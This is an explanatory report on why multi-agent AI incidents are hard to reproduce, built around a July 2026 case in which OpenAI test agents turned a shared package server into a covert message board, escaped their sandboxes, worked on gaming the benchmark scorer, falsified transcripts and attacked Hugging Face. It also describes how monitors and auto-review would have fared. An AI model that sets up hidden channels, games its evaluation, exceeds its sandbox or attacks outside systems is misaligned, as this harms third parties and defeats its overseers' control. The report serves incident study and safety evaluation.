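# Reproducing Multi-Agent AI Incidents When the Conditions Are Hard to Recreate

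## Why incidents among several agents are hard to reproduce

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. The model writes text that includes a command, such as a request to open a file or install a package. Software carries out the command and returns the result, and the model writes again. The harness is the software around the model that supplies the prompt, tools, memory and limits, such as how long a run may last. According to Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, testing an agent means testing the model and harness together. Changing the harness therefore changes the agent, even if the model stays the same.

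Operators usually run an agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that they intend it to stay inside. Each run leaves a transcript, the stored record of that one agent's inputs, tool calls and results. The transcript also includes the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers, if the operator keeps it. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, the final state of the environment. For example, an agent can end its run by saying it has booked a flight when the airline's database has no reservation.

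A multi-agent incident is harmful or unauthorised conduct that depended on several agents affecting one another. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in separate sandboxes found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared package server, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, gives the fullest outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Incidents like this are hard to reproduce because no single transcript contains the whole event, and rerunning one agent alone would not recreate it.

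### What reproducing an incident can mean

Programmers investigating a crash in ordinary software usually try to reproduce it. Reproducing an incident involving agents can mean several things, and success in one sense may be no evidence of success in another.

| Kind | What investigators do | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Build an account from surviving records, without running anything again | What happened, and in what order? |
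| Playback | Step through stored outputs in order, without calling the model | What had an agent seen and written at a given moment? |
| Exact re-execution | Run the system again so that every output and event recurs identically | Do the saved settings and inputs fix the whole course of events? |
| Re-run | Start the same setup again and let the models produce new outputs | Does this setup tend to end the same way? |
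| Behavioural reproduction | Build a new test that brings out the same kind of conduct, and count how often | Under which conditions do the models act like this, and at what rate? |
| Counterfactual replay | Restore a saved point in a run, change one thing, and run on many times | Did that one thing make a difference? |

Replaying a recorded run is very dependable because every answer comes from the record. The benchmark in *Chronicle* (2026), a proposal for turning recorded failures into software tests, covers six failed runs. Full replay made no model calls and produced an identical run in all 20 repetitions. An event with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring would replay just as reliably, so replay doesn't show how likely the event was.

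Exact re-execution is hard even without the model. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, took 71 archived failures from AppWorld, a test environment of simulated everyday apps in which agents do errands by writing code, and ran the recorded code again, unchanged, in a fresh copy. With the declared settings, 42 runs matched the originals in printed output, database changes and test verdict. When Liu and Lu also reset the random-number generator before every step, 68 matched. Most of the gap between the two settings was trivial. In 25 runs the first difference was wording about when a login token expired, and comparing only databases and verdicts cut the gap from 26 runs to four. Anyone who reports that a run "reproduced" therefore has to say what they compared. Two runs can also match on these measures while their internal states differ. In one pair the outputs and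 databases agreed, but an identical further command then left different data behind because the random-number generators had reached different positions.

Re-running a task calls the model again, and the outcome can change. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 200 web tasks to three multi-agent frameworks and collected 536 failures from the 600 runs. They restarted each failed task three times with the same model and with the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of words, set to zero. The same failure returned in 67.97% of the re-runs, and in all three re-runs for 41.42% of the failures. (If every failure had the same 68% chance of returning, the second figure would be about 31%, so some failures must be much more likely to return than others.) Successes were no more repeatable. Of 162 re-runs of tasks that had first succeeded, 85 failed.

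Those rates probably overstate how useful re-runs are for studying incidents. Almost nine in ten of the original runs had failed, so failure was the normal result on these tasks. Behavior that depended on one unlikely step should recur much less often.

Behavioural reproduction aims to recreate the type of incident rather than the original event. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026), a manifesto on the safety of agent populations, recommends generating a collective phenomenon from explicit starting conditions to find conditions sufficient to produce it. A test that reproduces the behaviour therefore shows one way it can arise, but the original agents may have arrived at it differently.

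Counterfactual replay is the only kind in the table aimed directly at finding causes, and it requires the most recorded information. Luan and colleagues built a tool that feeds recorded results back to the agents up to a chosen step and then lets them run live. The same failure returned in 80.78% of these runs, modestly more often than when runs started afresh. The gain was small partly because most of the replays could reuse only two or three recorded steps. The method also requires the program's own steps to be deterministic once the recorded results are in place, and somebody must have reset, isolated or restored the outside systems that matter.

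### Where a second run departs from the first

Random sampling is the most familiar cause. A language model gives a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and the software normally draws one at random. Setting the temperature to zero removes this random draw, but the outputs of hosted models still vary for numerical reasons. Some current frontier models may not accept a temperature setting at all, according to *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which proposes a method for tracing agent failures to particular steps. The paper's remedy is to record every input that could vary, treat the model call as the only one that nobody can force to repeat, and report how often replayed actions match.

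The variation compounds in a group because one agent's output becomes part of another's input. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) and *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) both make this point, and the second gives the example of an agent whose next step depends on another agent's unpredictable contribution. Suppose, hypothetically, that each consequential choice comes out the same way 99% of the time, independently of the others. One agent making 50 such choices would repeat its whole course about 60% of the time, while ten agents making 50 each would all repeat theirs only about 0.7% of the time.

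The order in which messages arrive can change the result even when the model has no randomness. Agents that run in parallel read and write whenever they are ready, and a slow network can swap two messages. In *ChronosAttack*, Vashagh (2026) delayed genuine tool responses without changing their wording, and in some settings the new order alone changed a current model's decision. One swap could be enough, although the four models differed and one was fairly stable. Shared files can also cause race conditions, which *S-Bus* (2026) defines as two agents reading the same version of a record, each preparing a change, and both writing as if the record had not changed since they read it. A list of which events depended on which does not show the order in which they happened, because several orders can satisfy the same dependencies. Luan and colleagues therefore store the observed order separately.

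Shared services also accumulate state. A package server, cache or database holds whatever earlier agents left in it, so an agent that arrives on the third day works in a different environment from one that arrived in the first hour. Running the same agents against an empty server is therefore a different experiment. The message board of July 2026, the unsanctioned channel that agents made out of the package server, was this kind of state. Some state is never written to disk. Liu and Lu found that AppWorld keeps its list of cancelled login tokens in the memory of a running program, so saved database changes do not include it.

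The number of agents can also change what a group does, as well as how much it does. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied a naming game in which two randomly picked agents each choose one of two words. Both gain if the words match and lose if they differ, and each agent remembers its recent encounters. The rules reward agreement only between pairs, yet nearly every population settled on one word. With one Llama model and the words "straight" and "gay", a lone agent leaned towards "straight", and this preference reversed only in groups of six or more. For a different model and pair of words, group size still affected the result at around 10,000 agents. A re-run with five agents could therefore be misleading about how a group of fifty behaves.

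In the same study, larger populations were more predictable, and above a threshold size every simulation that reached agreement ended on the same word. A full-scale re-run might therefore reproduce an incident more faithfully than a small one. But the agents were identical copies playing a two-word game, and Flint and colleagues ran the simulations on word probabilities they had extracted from the models beforehand. The thresholds are unlikely to carry over to agents with tools and open-ended tasks.

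*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is the standard statement of the wider claim that tests of individual agents cannot show how a group of them will behave. It argues that a system may work as intended locally and still contribute to serious harm across a network. In a small experiment for the paper, an old model (GPT-3.5) repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles. By the eighth rewrite, the share of factual questions it could answer from the text had fallen from about 96% to under 60%, a loss that a test of one rewrite would have largely missed. Hammond, Chan and colleagues also warn of chaos, meaning extreme sensitivity to starting conditions, though they knew of no case in frontier systems. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing the assembled system over many rounds, because failures that arise from interaction take time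 to emerge and spread. This is advice more than measurement, but it agrees with what Flint and colleagues measured.

A faithful re-run also needs the same checkpoint, or saved version of the model's weights. Most of the July 2026 activity came from an unreleased internal research model, which outsiders cannot run unless OpenAI lets them. A similar model is a doubtful substitute. In the naming game, single agents built on four different models had nearly the same preference between "her" and "his", but populations of two of the models settled on "her" and populations of the other two on "his". The harness version matters too. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* warns that an update to a shared framework can invalidate earlier tests of every agent that relies on it. Even the right weights don't show how the model acquired its tendencies. The news site The Decoder reported that,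 after the July incident, METR called for independent investigations into questions including whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour. Answering that question requires earlier checkpoints and training records.

Finally, the outside systems that the agents interacted with change after the incident. In one replay by Luan and colleagues, Wikipedia's interface rejected a request that it had answered in the original run. After a break-in, the change is bigger and deliberate, because the victim patches the weakness as soon as it can. Investigators also can't ethically test the real target again, because a faithful re-run would be a second attack. They have to build a stand-in and show that it resembles the original closely enough.

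### How scale makes rare acts likely

Numbers matter for a simpler reason as well. Let q be the chance that one agent, in the course of its run, starts a shared channel, and let N be the number of agents. If the agents act independently, the chance that none of them does so is (1 − q)^N, and the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − q)^N.

The figures below are invented and assume that q is 1 in 10,000.

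| Agents launched (N) | Chance that at least one starts a channel |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 1% |
| 1,000 | about 10% |
| 20,000 | about 86% |

The individual agent is the same in every row. An investigator who starts 100 agents will see no channel 99% of the time, although the full population of 20,000 would nearly always produce one. Even with 50 such re-runs, there is about a 61% chance that none of them will produce a channel.

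A channel matters only if another agent finds it, which widens the gap between the large run and a small re-run. Suppose, again with an invented number, that each of the other agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the channel. Among 20,000 agents, at least one is practically certain to find it, so the chance of a channel with at least two users stays at 86%. Among 100 agents, that chance drops to about 0.09%. This one extra step makes the small re-run more than 900 times less likely to show the event, compared with roughly 90 times before. In July 2026 OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and one of them started the main board.

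The formula's weak point is its assumption of independence, which is doubtful even before any channel exists between the agents. Copies of one model share its dispositions, so they can fail in the same way, and Hammond and colleagues list correlated failures among the risks of building many agents on few models. A flaw in one batch of tasks could also raise q for every agent working on that batch and leave it near zero for the rest. A re-run that used only the other tasks would then show nothing, however many agents it had.

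There has been some progress on predicting rare behaviour in single models from small tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) addresses the gap between test sets of hundreds or thousands of queries and deployed systems that process billions a day. Its method measures how likely each test query is to elicit the behaviour, tracks how the highest of those probabilities rise as the sample grows, and extrapolates to larger samples, for example from 1,000 queries to 100,000. The forecasts can be sensitive to the choice of test queries. They also concern queries that a model answers one at a time, whereas a channel between agents arises from interactions among many runs.

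### What a re-run without an incident proves

The usual way to express the uncertainty in a measured rate is a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in, say, 95% of repeated experiments. When an experiment produces no events in n runs, the best estimate of the rate is zero, but the interval still has an upper end. This is the highest true rate p at which n empty runs in a row would still have at least a 5% chance of happening. The chance of n empty runs is (1 − p)^n, and setting that equal to 0.05 gives p of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The upper end is therefore about 10% after 30 empty runs and about 1% after 300.

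Medicine has long used the rule for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who pool clinical studies, recommends it for samples above 30 and warns that "zero events detected" does not show that a treatment is harmless. It also tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the original researchers looked, and for how long. Both questions apply to re-runs of agent incidents. If nobody monitored the package server, the re-run would record no channels there, whatever the agents did. If the re-run stopped after an hour, it would miss anything that needed a day to build up.

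The rule of three requires independent runs, and agents that can share a channel are not independent, because one agent's discovery changes what hundreds of others do next. Suppose a laboratory starts 20,000 agents around a shared server and no group attack follows. Dividing 3 by 20,000 would give an upper bound of 0.015%, but this wrongly treats each agent as a separate run. For a question about what the group does, the unit to count is the population, and the laboratory has observed only one. The rule of three is too rough for so small a number, but an exact calculation with n = 1 gives an upper bound of 95%, which excludes very few possible rates. Ten independent populations with no group attack would lower the bound to about 26%.

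Flint and colleagues counted this way, with 1,000 whole-population runs for each condition in their main comparison. This was feasible because they used stored probabilities instead of live model calls. With live agents, costs rise quickly. To lower the upper bound to 1% for a population of 20,000, a laboratory would need about 300 runs without an incident, or six million agents. Each run would also need a fresh copy of the shared services, since anything left on the server from one run would mean the next was not independent of it.

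## The July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident and the conditions it needed

The agents in the July 2026 incident were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that tests whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. An agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a flag, a piece of data held on the target system. OpenAI ran the benchmark without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests, to measure the most its models could do. Each agent had its own sandbox with no direct internet access, but all of them could install software packages from one internal server running Artifactory.

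On August 26, 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident and METR published its own investigation. METR focused on July 7 to 13, while OpenAI's report also covered the months before and the week after. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is shorter and has more on the possible causes.

### From the restart to the discovery

After an outage, OpenAI put a rebuilt package server online on July 6 and restarted its cyber evaluations on July 7. It launched tens of thousands of agents on several models. METR found that by 17:00 UTC on July 8, some of the agents were using the server to leave one another messages. At about 23:00, an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 posted in a different part of the server to ask for ideas about its task, and that part became the main message board. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there.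 About 1,200 agents had taken part by the end of July 13.

The early messages were mostly about solving tasks. By July 10 most messages were about ways to fool the program that scored the benchmark. That morning an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed on the internet, and posted them to the board. Early on July 11 the same agent got a Hugging Face server to return private data. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in, and by the afternoon some were running their own commands on Hugging Face's production systems. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

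Around 01:30 on July 12, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at the same time. By early that morning, all eleven agents that METR's analysis ranked as the main coordinators of the attack were gone. METR does not know why, but suspects that an outside process killed them, because it saw no agents discussing a time when many budgets would run out together. Activity had already fallen a long way when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13. Anyone re-running the attack would therefore have to guess the cause of one of the events that ended it.

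Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. Willison (2026) recounts that the company knew then that an AI agent system had attacked it, but not which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. On July 19 a security tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's package server. On July 20 investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. This helped connect the two investigations, a week after the attack had ended. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21.

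### Unsolved tasks and a misread scorer

Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. These make up 22% of the benchmark, yet OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from this group. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

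The ratio does not depend on how many tasks the agents discussed. If OpenAI counted each task once, the agents discussed at most about 213, because 93% of any larger number would exceed 198. In that case, they discussed at most about 15 of the 700 solved tasks.

Some of this gap may come from running time rather than from difficulty itself. An agent that solves its task stops, while a stuck agent keeps running and has more time to come across the board. The figure of 47 therefore reflects both a stronger reason to look for help and more time to find it. A laboratory could separate the two by running all its agents for the same length of time, whether or not they had solved their tasks.

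A task that no model has solved may still be possible, and some impossible tasks may have been recorded as solved. METR cites an estimate by the benchmark's authors that 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to attack through the intended weakness. That would be roughly 270 to 360 tasks, well above the 198 that no model has solved, although an impossible task should never have a correct answer on record. OpenAI's scoring may explain the difference. Its version of the benchmark checked only whether the flag was right, not how the agent had obtained it, so an agent could get credit for an impossible task by another route. The estimate may also be too high. Either way, a test set made only from the 198 unsolved tasks could leave out impossible tasks on which some model had found a shortcut.

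Within hours of the main board's first message, agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task, and they could have earned a perfect score by submitting these flags. They held back because they had read in the benchmark's published paper about a second check, on whether an agent had used the intended weakness. Their instructions also said that other approaches would fail. OpenAI had not built that check into its version, but the agents reasoned as if it were real, and much of what followed, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to get past it.

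The agents' motives affect what a reproduction would need to contain. In its first public statement, on July 21, OpenAI said that the models had broken in to get test solutions from Hugging Face's database. METR later had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The model labeled about 60% as mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30% as mainly trying to find solutions or records of other agents' runs. METR did not have time to check these labels closely, and it thinks the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Still, a laboratory working only from the July statement might have planted answers for agents to steal and left out the published paper, which gave the agents a reason to keep going after they had the flag.

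The paper also came out late, on May 11, 2026, according to Willison. OpenAI reports that some agents read it and the benchmark's public code after gaining internet access. So the agents' first escape from their sandboxes helped create the motive for the later attack.

### Long runs in large numbers

OpenAI gave its agents a range of reasoning budgets, some far larger than any in its products, and many agents ran for days. It found that agents allowed to work longer were more likely to probe their sandboxes and eventually join the board. Because OpenAI set the budgets itself, this comparison is cleaner than the one between tasks, provided that each budget level had a similar mix of tasks. But an agent that runs longer also has more time to find an existing board, so the same budgets would probably produce lower rates on an empty server.

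A short test could easily miss the start of a board. According to METR, the founding agent sent its first message to other agents seven hours after discovering that it could write to the server. In between, it tested what else this let it do and concluded that its task was impossible. OpenAI dates the new board to 16:01 on July 8 and METR to about 23:00, which fits if OpenAI counted the first write and METR the first message. A six-hour limit would have stopped this agent before it messaged anyone. About 54 more hours passed before a Hugging Face server first leaked data.

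It also mattered that agents had different amounts of budget left. About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and much more of its budget left. The founder passed on its notes, and the new agent went on to organise hundreds of others. Coordinators also recruited agents that had almost run out of budget for experiments likely to ruin their own tasks, such as deliberately taking down the program they were supposed to attack. A laboratory that started every agent together on the same budget would lose much of this division between long-lived organisers and short-lived volunteers.

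The handover depended on two agents having the same task. If 20,000 agents covered all 898 tasks, each task would have had about 22 agents on average. METR saw agents with identical tasks form teams. A smaller re-run with one agent per task could use the whole benchmark and still contain no such teams.

Few agents found the board. The 1,200 that used it were at most about 6% of the total, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined quickly, though some may have taken part only briefly. A laboratory could study how readily agents join an attack by showing a few of them a ready-made board, but it would need a large population to find out how often a board appears. The 90% figure comes from agents reading the same messages in a single population, so it is much weaker evidence than 533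 separate experiments would be.

### The shared server and the model's training

OpenAI ran its own package server partly as a safety measure, so that sandboxes would not have to contact public package sites directly. But the server did not keep its users' activity separate, and agents could notice one another's downloads before any of them had written a message.

In May, agents had written their notes using a login that OpenAI gave to all of them. During the July rebuild, OpenAI stopped giving this login to new research runs and blocked the route agents had used to take control of the server. Agents then found a way to post messages without logging in, so a board could form without the shared login. The rebuild is the closest thing in the incident to an experiment on its causes, because OpenAI changed the server while the benchmark and the main model stayed the same. However, OpenAI did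 not intend it as an experiment, and the rebuild changed several things at once.

According to METR, about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. The two models are comparable in scale, but OpenAI had trained the research model specifically for persistence and for collaboration between agents. Sol agents also used the board, and one repeated an attack technique that another agent had developed. Agents therefore did not need the research model's particular training to join an existing board, but it is unknown whether Sol agents would have started one. The 95-to-5 split does not show which model was more inclined to join unless we also know how many agents were launched on each.

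OpenAI searched its training records for the origins of the behaviour. In rare cases, agents in training had left notes in shared systems, often as an external memory. Agents that found these notes sometimes inferred that other agents were present and began using the same place to collaborate. OpenAI believes this behaviour began with training on an official collaboration tool and that later training reinforced it. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication changed little, but more serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

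The research model was also in training while the first board was in use. Wiping the server deleted the old messages but could not remove anything the model had learned from them from its weights. The agents of July 8 may therefore have been more likely to build a board than agents that had never trained while one was in use. This is plausible but unproven. Testing it would require comparing the research model with a version trained without a board, or at least with checkpoints from before the board appeared. OpenAI has moved the model family's checkpoints to restricted storage, so the second comparison may still be possible.

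### How rare the combination was

OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier caused by a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". It names impossible tasks, models that persist over long tasks, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. The first two were regular parts of the setup, since every full run of the benchmark includes its impossible tasks and OpenAI had deliberately trained the research model to persist. Together, the chronologies from OpenAI and METR show that messages between agents had also appeared before.

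| Date in 2026 (UTC) | State of the server | What agents did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–13 | Original server | One agent left a note asking for a missing file, and others began finding and writing similar notes |
| June 17 | A second copy of the server | Agents exchanged the first confirmed two-way coordination message there |
| July 8, by 17:00 | Rebuilt, with old messages gone | Agents began using a new channel |
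| July 8, about 23:00 | Same rebuilt server | Another agent started the main board |
| After July 13 | Same server, with messages still on it | Later agents found the main board again and copied its method of signing messages |

The two channels of July 8 are the best evidence that message boards could recur. Both arose on an emptied server within about 26 hours of the first agent runs in METR's records, and the founder of the main board did not know about the earlier channel. METR found further channels elsewhere on the server, and OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May. The return of agents after July 13 is weaker evidence, because those agents found messages that others had left behind.

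Other parts of the pattern also recurred. OpenAI records that agents in other research runs used exposed Hugging Face credentials on May 13 and on May 26, when they also created a repository there. OpenAI has no evidence that the May 26 activity was connected to the July break-in. Agents gained administrator control of the package server on June 26, July 13 and July 19. The agents on July 19 were running on a different internal model and used key material that earlier agents had left on the server.

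The break-in to Hugging Face's production systems happened only once in this record. It depended on particular discoveries, including the July 10 credentials and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software. In May, by contrast, agents were looking for missing files and reached Hugging Face through user accounts. OpenAI's description therefore fits the full course of events much better than the message boards.

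OpenAI's reports do not say how many comparable batches of agents ran without a similar course of events, so it is impossible to tell how rare the full course of events was. The repeated boards are not independent observations either, because related models produced them on the same kind of server. OpenAI may well be right that agents improvised channels only in "rare cases" during training, if that means a low rate per agent. With tens of thousands of agents, even a low rate could make a board likely.

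Some people at OpenAI also had reason to expect another board. An internal team saw an agent using one in late May. On June 27, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package server as an improvised message board, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling the security incident it opened on July 5, after the outage, did not know about the board or grasp the importance of the communication. The company now accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signs. The July board was unexpected mainly because the people making decisions did not have this information.

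### OpenAI's test after the incident

After the incident, OpenAI built a behavioural reproduction, an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI reports that the rate "can drop over 100x" when the model runs with a production harness and system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's request.

OpenAI's technical report gives this result twice, with different details. One passage names the ChatGPT harness, as does OpenAI's shorter account. The other passage names the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and calls the experiments preliminary. This second passage puts the rate at less than 1% of the baseline, which is the same hundredfold fall. The two passages could describe the same experiment or different ones.

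The result matters because OpenAI can control the setup in which its models run. Its research evaluations use lighter, more generic system prompts than its products do. If a different setup can make the behaviour roughly a hundred times less frequent, the model's weights alone do not determine how often it occurs. But the comparison changed the harness and the prompt together, so their effects cannot be separated.

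The evaluation also leaves out most of the other conditions. OpenAI does not describe it as running many agents or giving them a way to find one another. The July agents received requests, deadlines and encouragement from other agents, which sometimes overcame their hesitation. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent wrote that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A prompt that keeps a lone agent within its task may work less well when the agent receives hundreds of such messages.

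An evaluation that counts only compromised infrastructure could also miss the first step. Agents could post on the main board with only the permissions they needed to install packages, so the evaluation might record no problem in a run where they had already set up a working channel.

The model was probably different too, because OpenAI stopped all use of the research model by July 25 and told METR that even OpenAI's own researchers could not query it. OpenAI could have tested that model only by running the evaluation in the few days before then or by making an exception. OpenAI had also removed Artifactory from the research environment where the incident began, so the new evaluation needed either a stand-in for that server or other infrastructure for the agents to attack.

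OpenAI has not published which models it tested, how many runs it made, or confidence intervals for the rates. These details matter for a claim this large, because confirming a very low rate takes many runs. If a model compromises infrastructure in 10% of baseline runs, a hundredfold fall would bring the rate to 0.1%. By the rule of three, OpenAI would need about 3,000 runs without a compromise to put the upper bound there. After 300 such runs, the upper bound would still be 1%, which would support only a tenfold fall. The word "can" in the claim may also mean that the hundredfold fall was the best result among several models or settings.

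Even if the production setup really cut each agent's chance of compromising infrastructure a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%, at least one of 20,000 independent agents would still probably do so. In July, one agent's discovery could quickly become available to hundreds of others through the board. The production setup would also be absent from many of the tests that worry OpenAI most, because OpenAI runs those without production safeguards to see what a model can do.

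OpenAI also tested two safeguards on records from the incident. The first was its auto-review system, which uses a second model to check risky actions before they go ahead. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. The second was a monitor that reads agents' chains of thought. OpenAI says the monitor's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

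Both results come from applying a safeguard to actions that had already happened, so they can show what it would have flagged but not what the agents would have done after a block. METR found that agents frequently looked for ways around automated security checks, so some would probably have tried another route. OpenAI had also used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitoring better at catching this kind of behaviour, so a good result on the same incident is weaker evidence than a good result on a new one. An alert would not necessarily have ended the run either. On June 27, responders had investigated one, found the board and let the evaluation continue.

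## How METR and Redwood Research reconstructed the incident from records

The outside investigators reconstructed the July incident from records. They could not question the internal research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

Two METR staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, did the work with Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, whom METR contracted. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices between July 29 and August 16, 2026, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the records. It used roughly $400,000 worth, about $300 per transcript.

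### Three visits and a growing set of records

The first main source was a copy of the message board. On July 20 OpenAI had copied the part of the package server that held the board, about 20 million files and directories. Agents began the names of their messages with the same two letters, and METR worked with the roughly 1.2 million entries that had this prefix. Most of these were fragments, because agents cut each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post it. After grouping the fragments, METR counted about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, plus a few thousand more that it could not classify with confidence. It decoded about three quarters of the files but opened far fewer. An OpenAI researcher helped METR check the other 18.8 million entries, which did not look like deliberate messages.

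The second source was a set of transcripts that included the agents' raw chains of thought. As this set grew with each visit, METR felt able to conclude more.

| Visit | Transcripts | Board entries | What METR could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, then about 285 | About 150,000, then 1.2 million on the last day | Nothing with confidence |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | 1.2 million | What kinds of message agents sent, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
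| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | Who wrote and read most messages, and how the large projects developed |

OpenAI had chosen the early transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. This was a sensible way to find the agents most involved in the attack, but it gave little indication of how typical they were. For the third visit, OpenAI simply took every ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to 13 that contained the board's address, which gave 1,074 from the internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of these were already in the earlier set.

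Sol agents accounted for about 10% of the transcripts that mentioned the board but only about 5% of the roughly 700 attackers. By this count, about 30% of the Sol agents that came across the board joined the attack, compared with about 60% of the agents on the research model. These estimates are rough because the shares are rounded, and the gap may not come from the models themselves, since the Sol agents may have had smaller budgets or arrived at different times.

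METR could easily have published on the smaller set of records. On August 3 it proposed collecting a much broader set, but said it would accept the existing records if its report could describe what was missing. OpenAI chose the existing records because collecting the rest would have taken substantial extra time. In its August 7 draft, METR warned that its transcripts covered only a minority of the attack. Five days later OpenAI confirmed this with a larger test and invited the investigators back to see a fuller set.

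### Working out when things happened

The transcripts listed each agent's actions in order, but they had only approximate start and end times and no times for individual actions. OpenAI told METR that it could not recover the missing times within the available time and computing budget. Without them, METR could not reliably compare the timing of different agents' actions, so it would often be unable to tell whether an agent had invented a technique or copied it.

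METR solved this by looking for moments when an agent had seen the current time, such as when it ran a command that prints the date or received a reply from a website that included the time. An AI analyst wrote a script to collect these times and discard any that conflicted with the order of the transcript or with its start and end times. For some agents, METR also used the time their first message appeared on the board.

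METR estimated when each step happened by spacing the steps evenly between two clock readings. Suppose an agent saw 10:00 at step 200 and 10:10 at step 240. Step 220 is halfway between them, so METR would date it to 10:05. These estimates can be wrong because steps take different amounts of time. If step 201 was a program that ran for nine minutes, the agent would have reached step 220 after 10:09.

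METR extended the line before the first reading or after the last only if at least four nearby readings fitted a steady pace. Otherwise it used the recorded start or end time. It also adjusted for container resets, which return an agent's computing environment to an earlier state, but OpenAI redacted the details of that adjustment.

To test the method, METR hid one clock reading at a time and estimated it from the others. Across about 139,000 checks, the median error was about 12 seconds. About 90% of estimates were within a minute, and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst was off by about nine hours, but the fifth worst was off by only about 20 minutes.

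METR acknowledges that these figures overstate how well the method works. Clock readings tend to cluster, so a hidden reading usually had others close to it, unlike an action in a long stretch without readings. The test also required a reading on each side of the hidden one, which left out the beginnings and ends of transcripts. METR expects some estimated times in these places to be wrong by hours.

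A second test avoided some of these problems but was much smaller. OpenAI supplied exact times for 20 actions, ten of which fell between clock readings. METR's estimates for those ten were correct to within a few minutes. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three.

Small timing errors matter when agents copy one another quickly. METR identified the first widely noticed demonstration that an agent could falsify part of its own transcript, but its estimated times put three other agents earlier. Those agents may have discovered this independently, or the times may be wrong. Another apparent case was dated to before the board existed, which METR thinks is a mistake.

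The misconduct that METR was investigating also made the agents' actions easier to date. Agents often saw the real time because they had reached the internet, which OpenAI had not intended. If the sandboxes had worked better, the agents would have seen the real time less often.

### Checking for missing transcripts

If OpenAI's search missed an agent, the remaining transcripts might not show it, so METR used the board as a check. It drew messages at random, excluding files, and searched the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. If it couldn't find the author, something was missing from the transcripts.

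The table gives the results with 95% confidence intervals, worked out from the reported counts by the exact method for proportions.

| Test | Messages | Authors found | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's search of the early set | 15 about the attack | 3 (20%) | 4% to 48% |
| OpenAI's more detailed search for the same messages | 15 about the attack | 6 (40%) | 16% to 68% |
| OpenAI's larger test of the early set | About 300 about the attack | About 25% | 20% to 30% |
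| METR's search of the final set | 100 on any subject | 99 (99%) | 94.6% to nearly 100% |

The first sample was so small because only 15 of the 100 messages METR drew concerned the attack. Three authors out of 15 was enough to show that the early set was seriously incomplete, but not to estimate how much was missing.

Most of the improvement from 20% to 99% came from the extra transcripts, though the two figures are not directly comparable because the 20% covers only messages about the attack and the 99% covers messages of every kind. METR also searched more thoroughly the second time, telling its AI analyst to try other approaches whenever it failed. That extra effort could have made a real difference, since OpenAI's repeat search doubled the number of authors found without adding any transcripts. The best figure for the early set is probably OpenAI's estimate of about 30%, which allows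 for some authors that its larger test had missed.

In the final test, METR traced 93 messages to the exact actions that posted them. For six more, it found an agent that had probably written either the message or a program that posted it, but not the action itself. (METR's breakdown of these six has seven entries, probably because one message fits two categories.) METR could not identify an author for one message.

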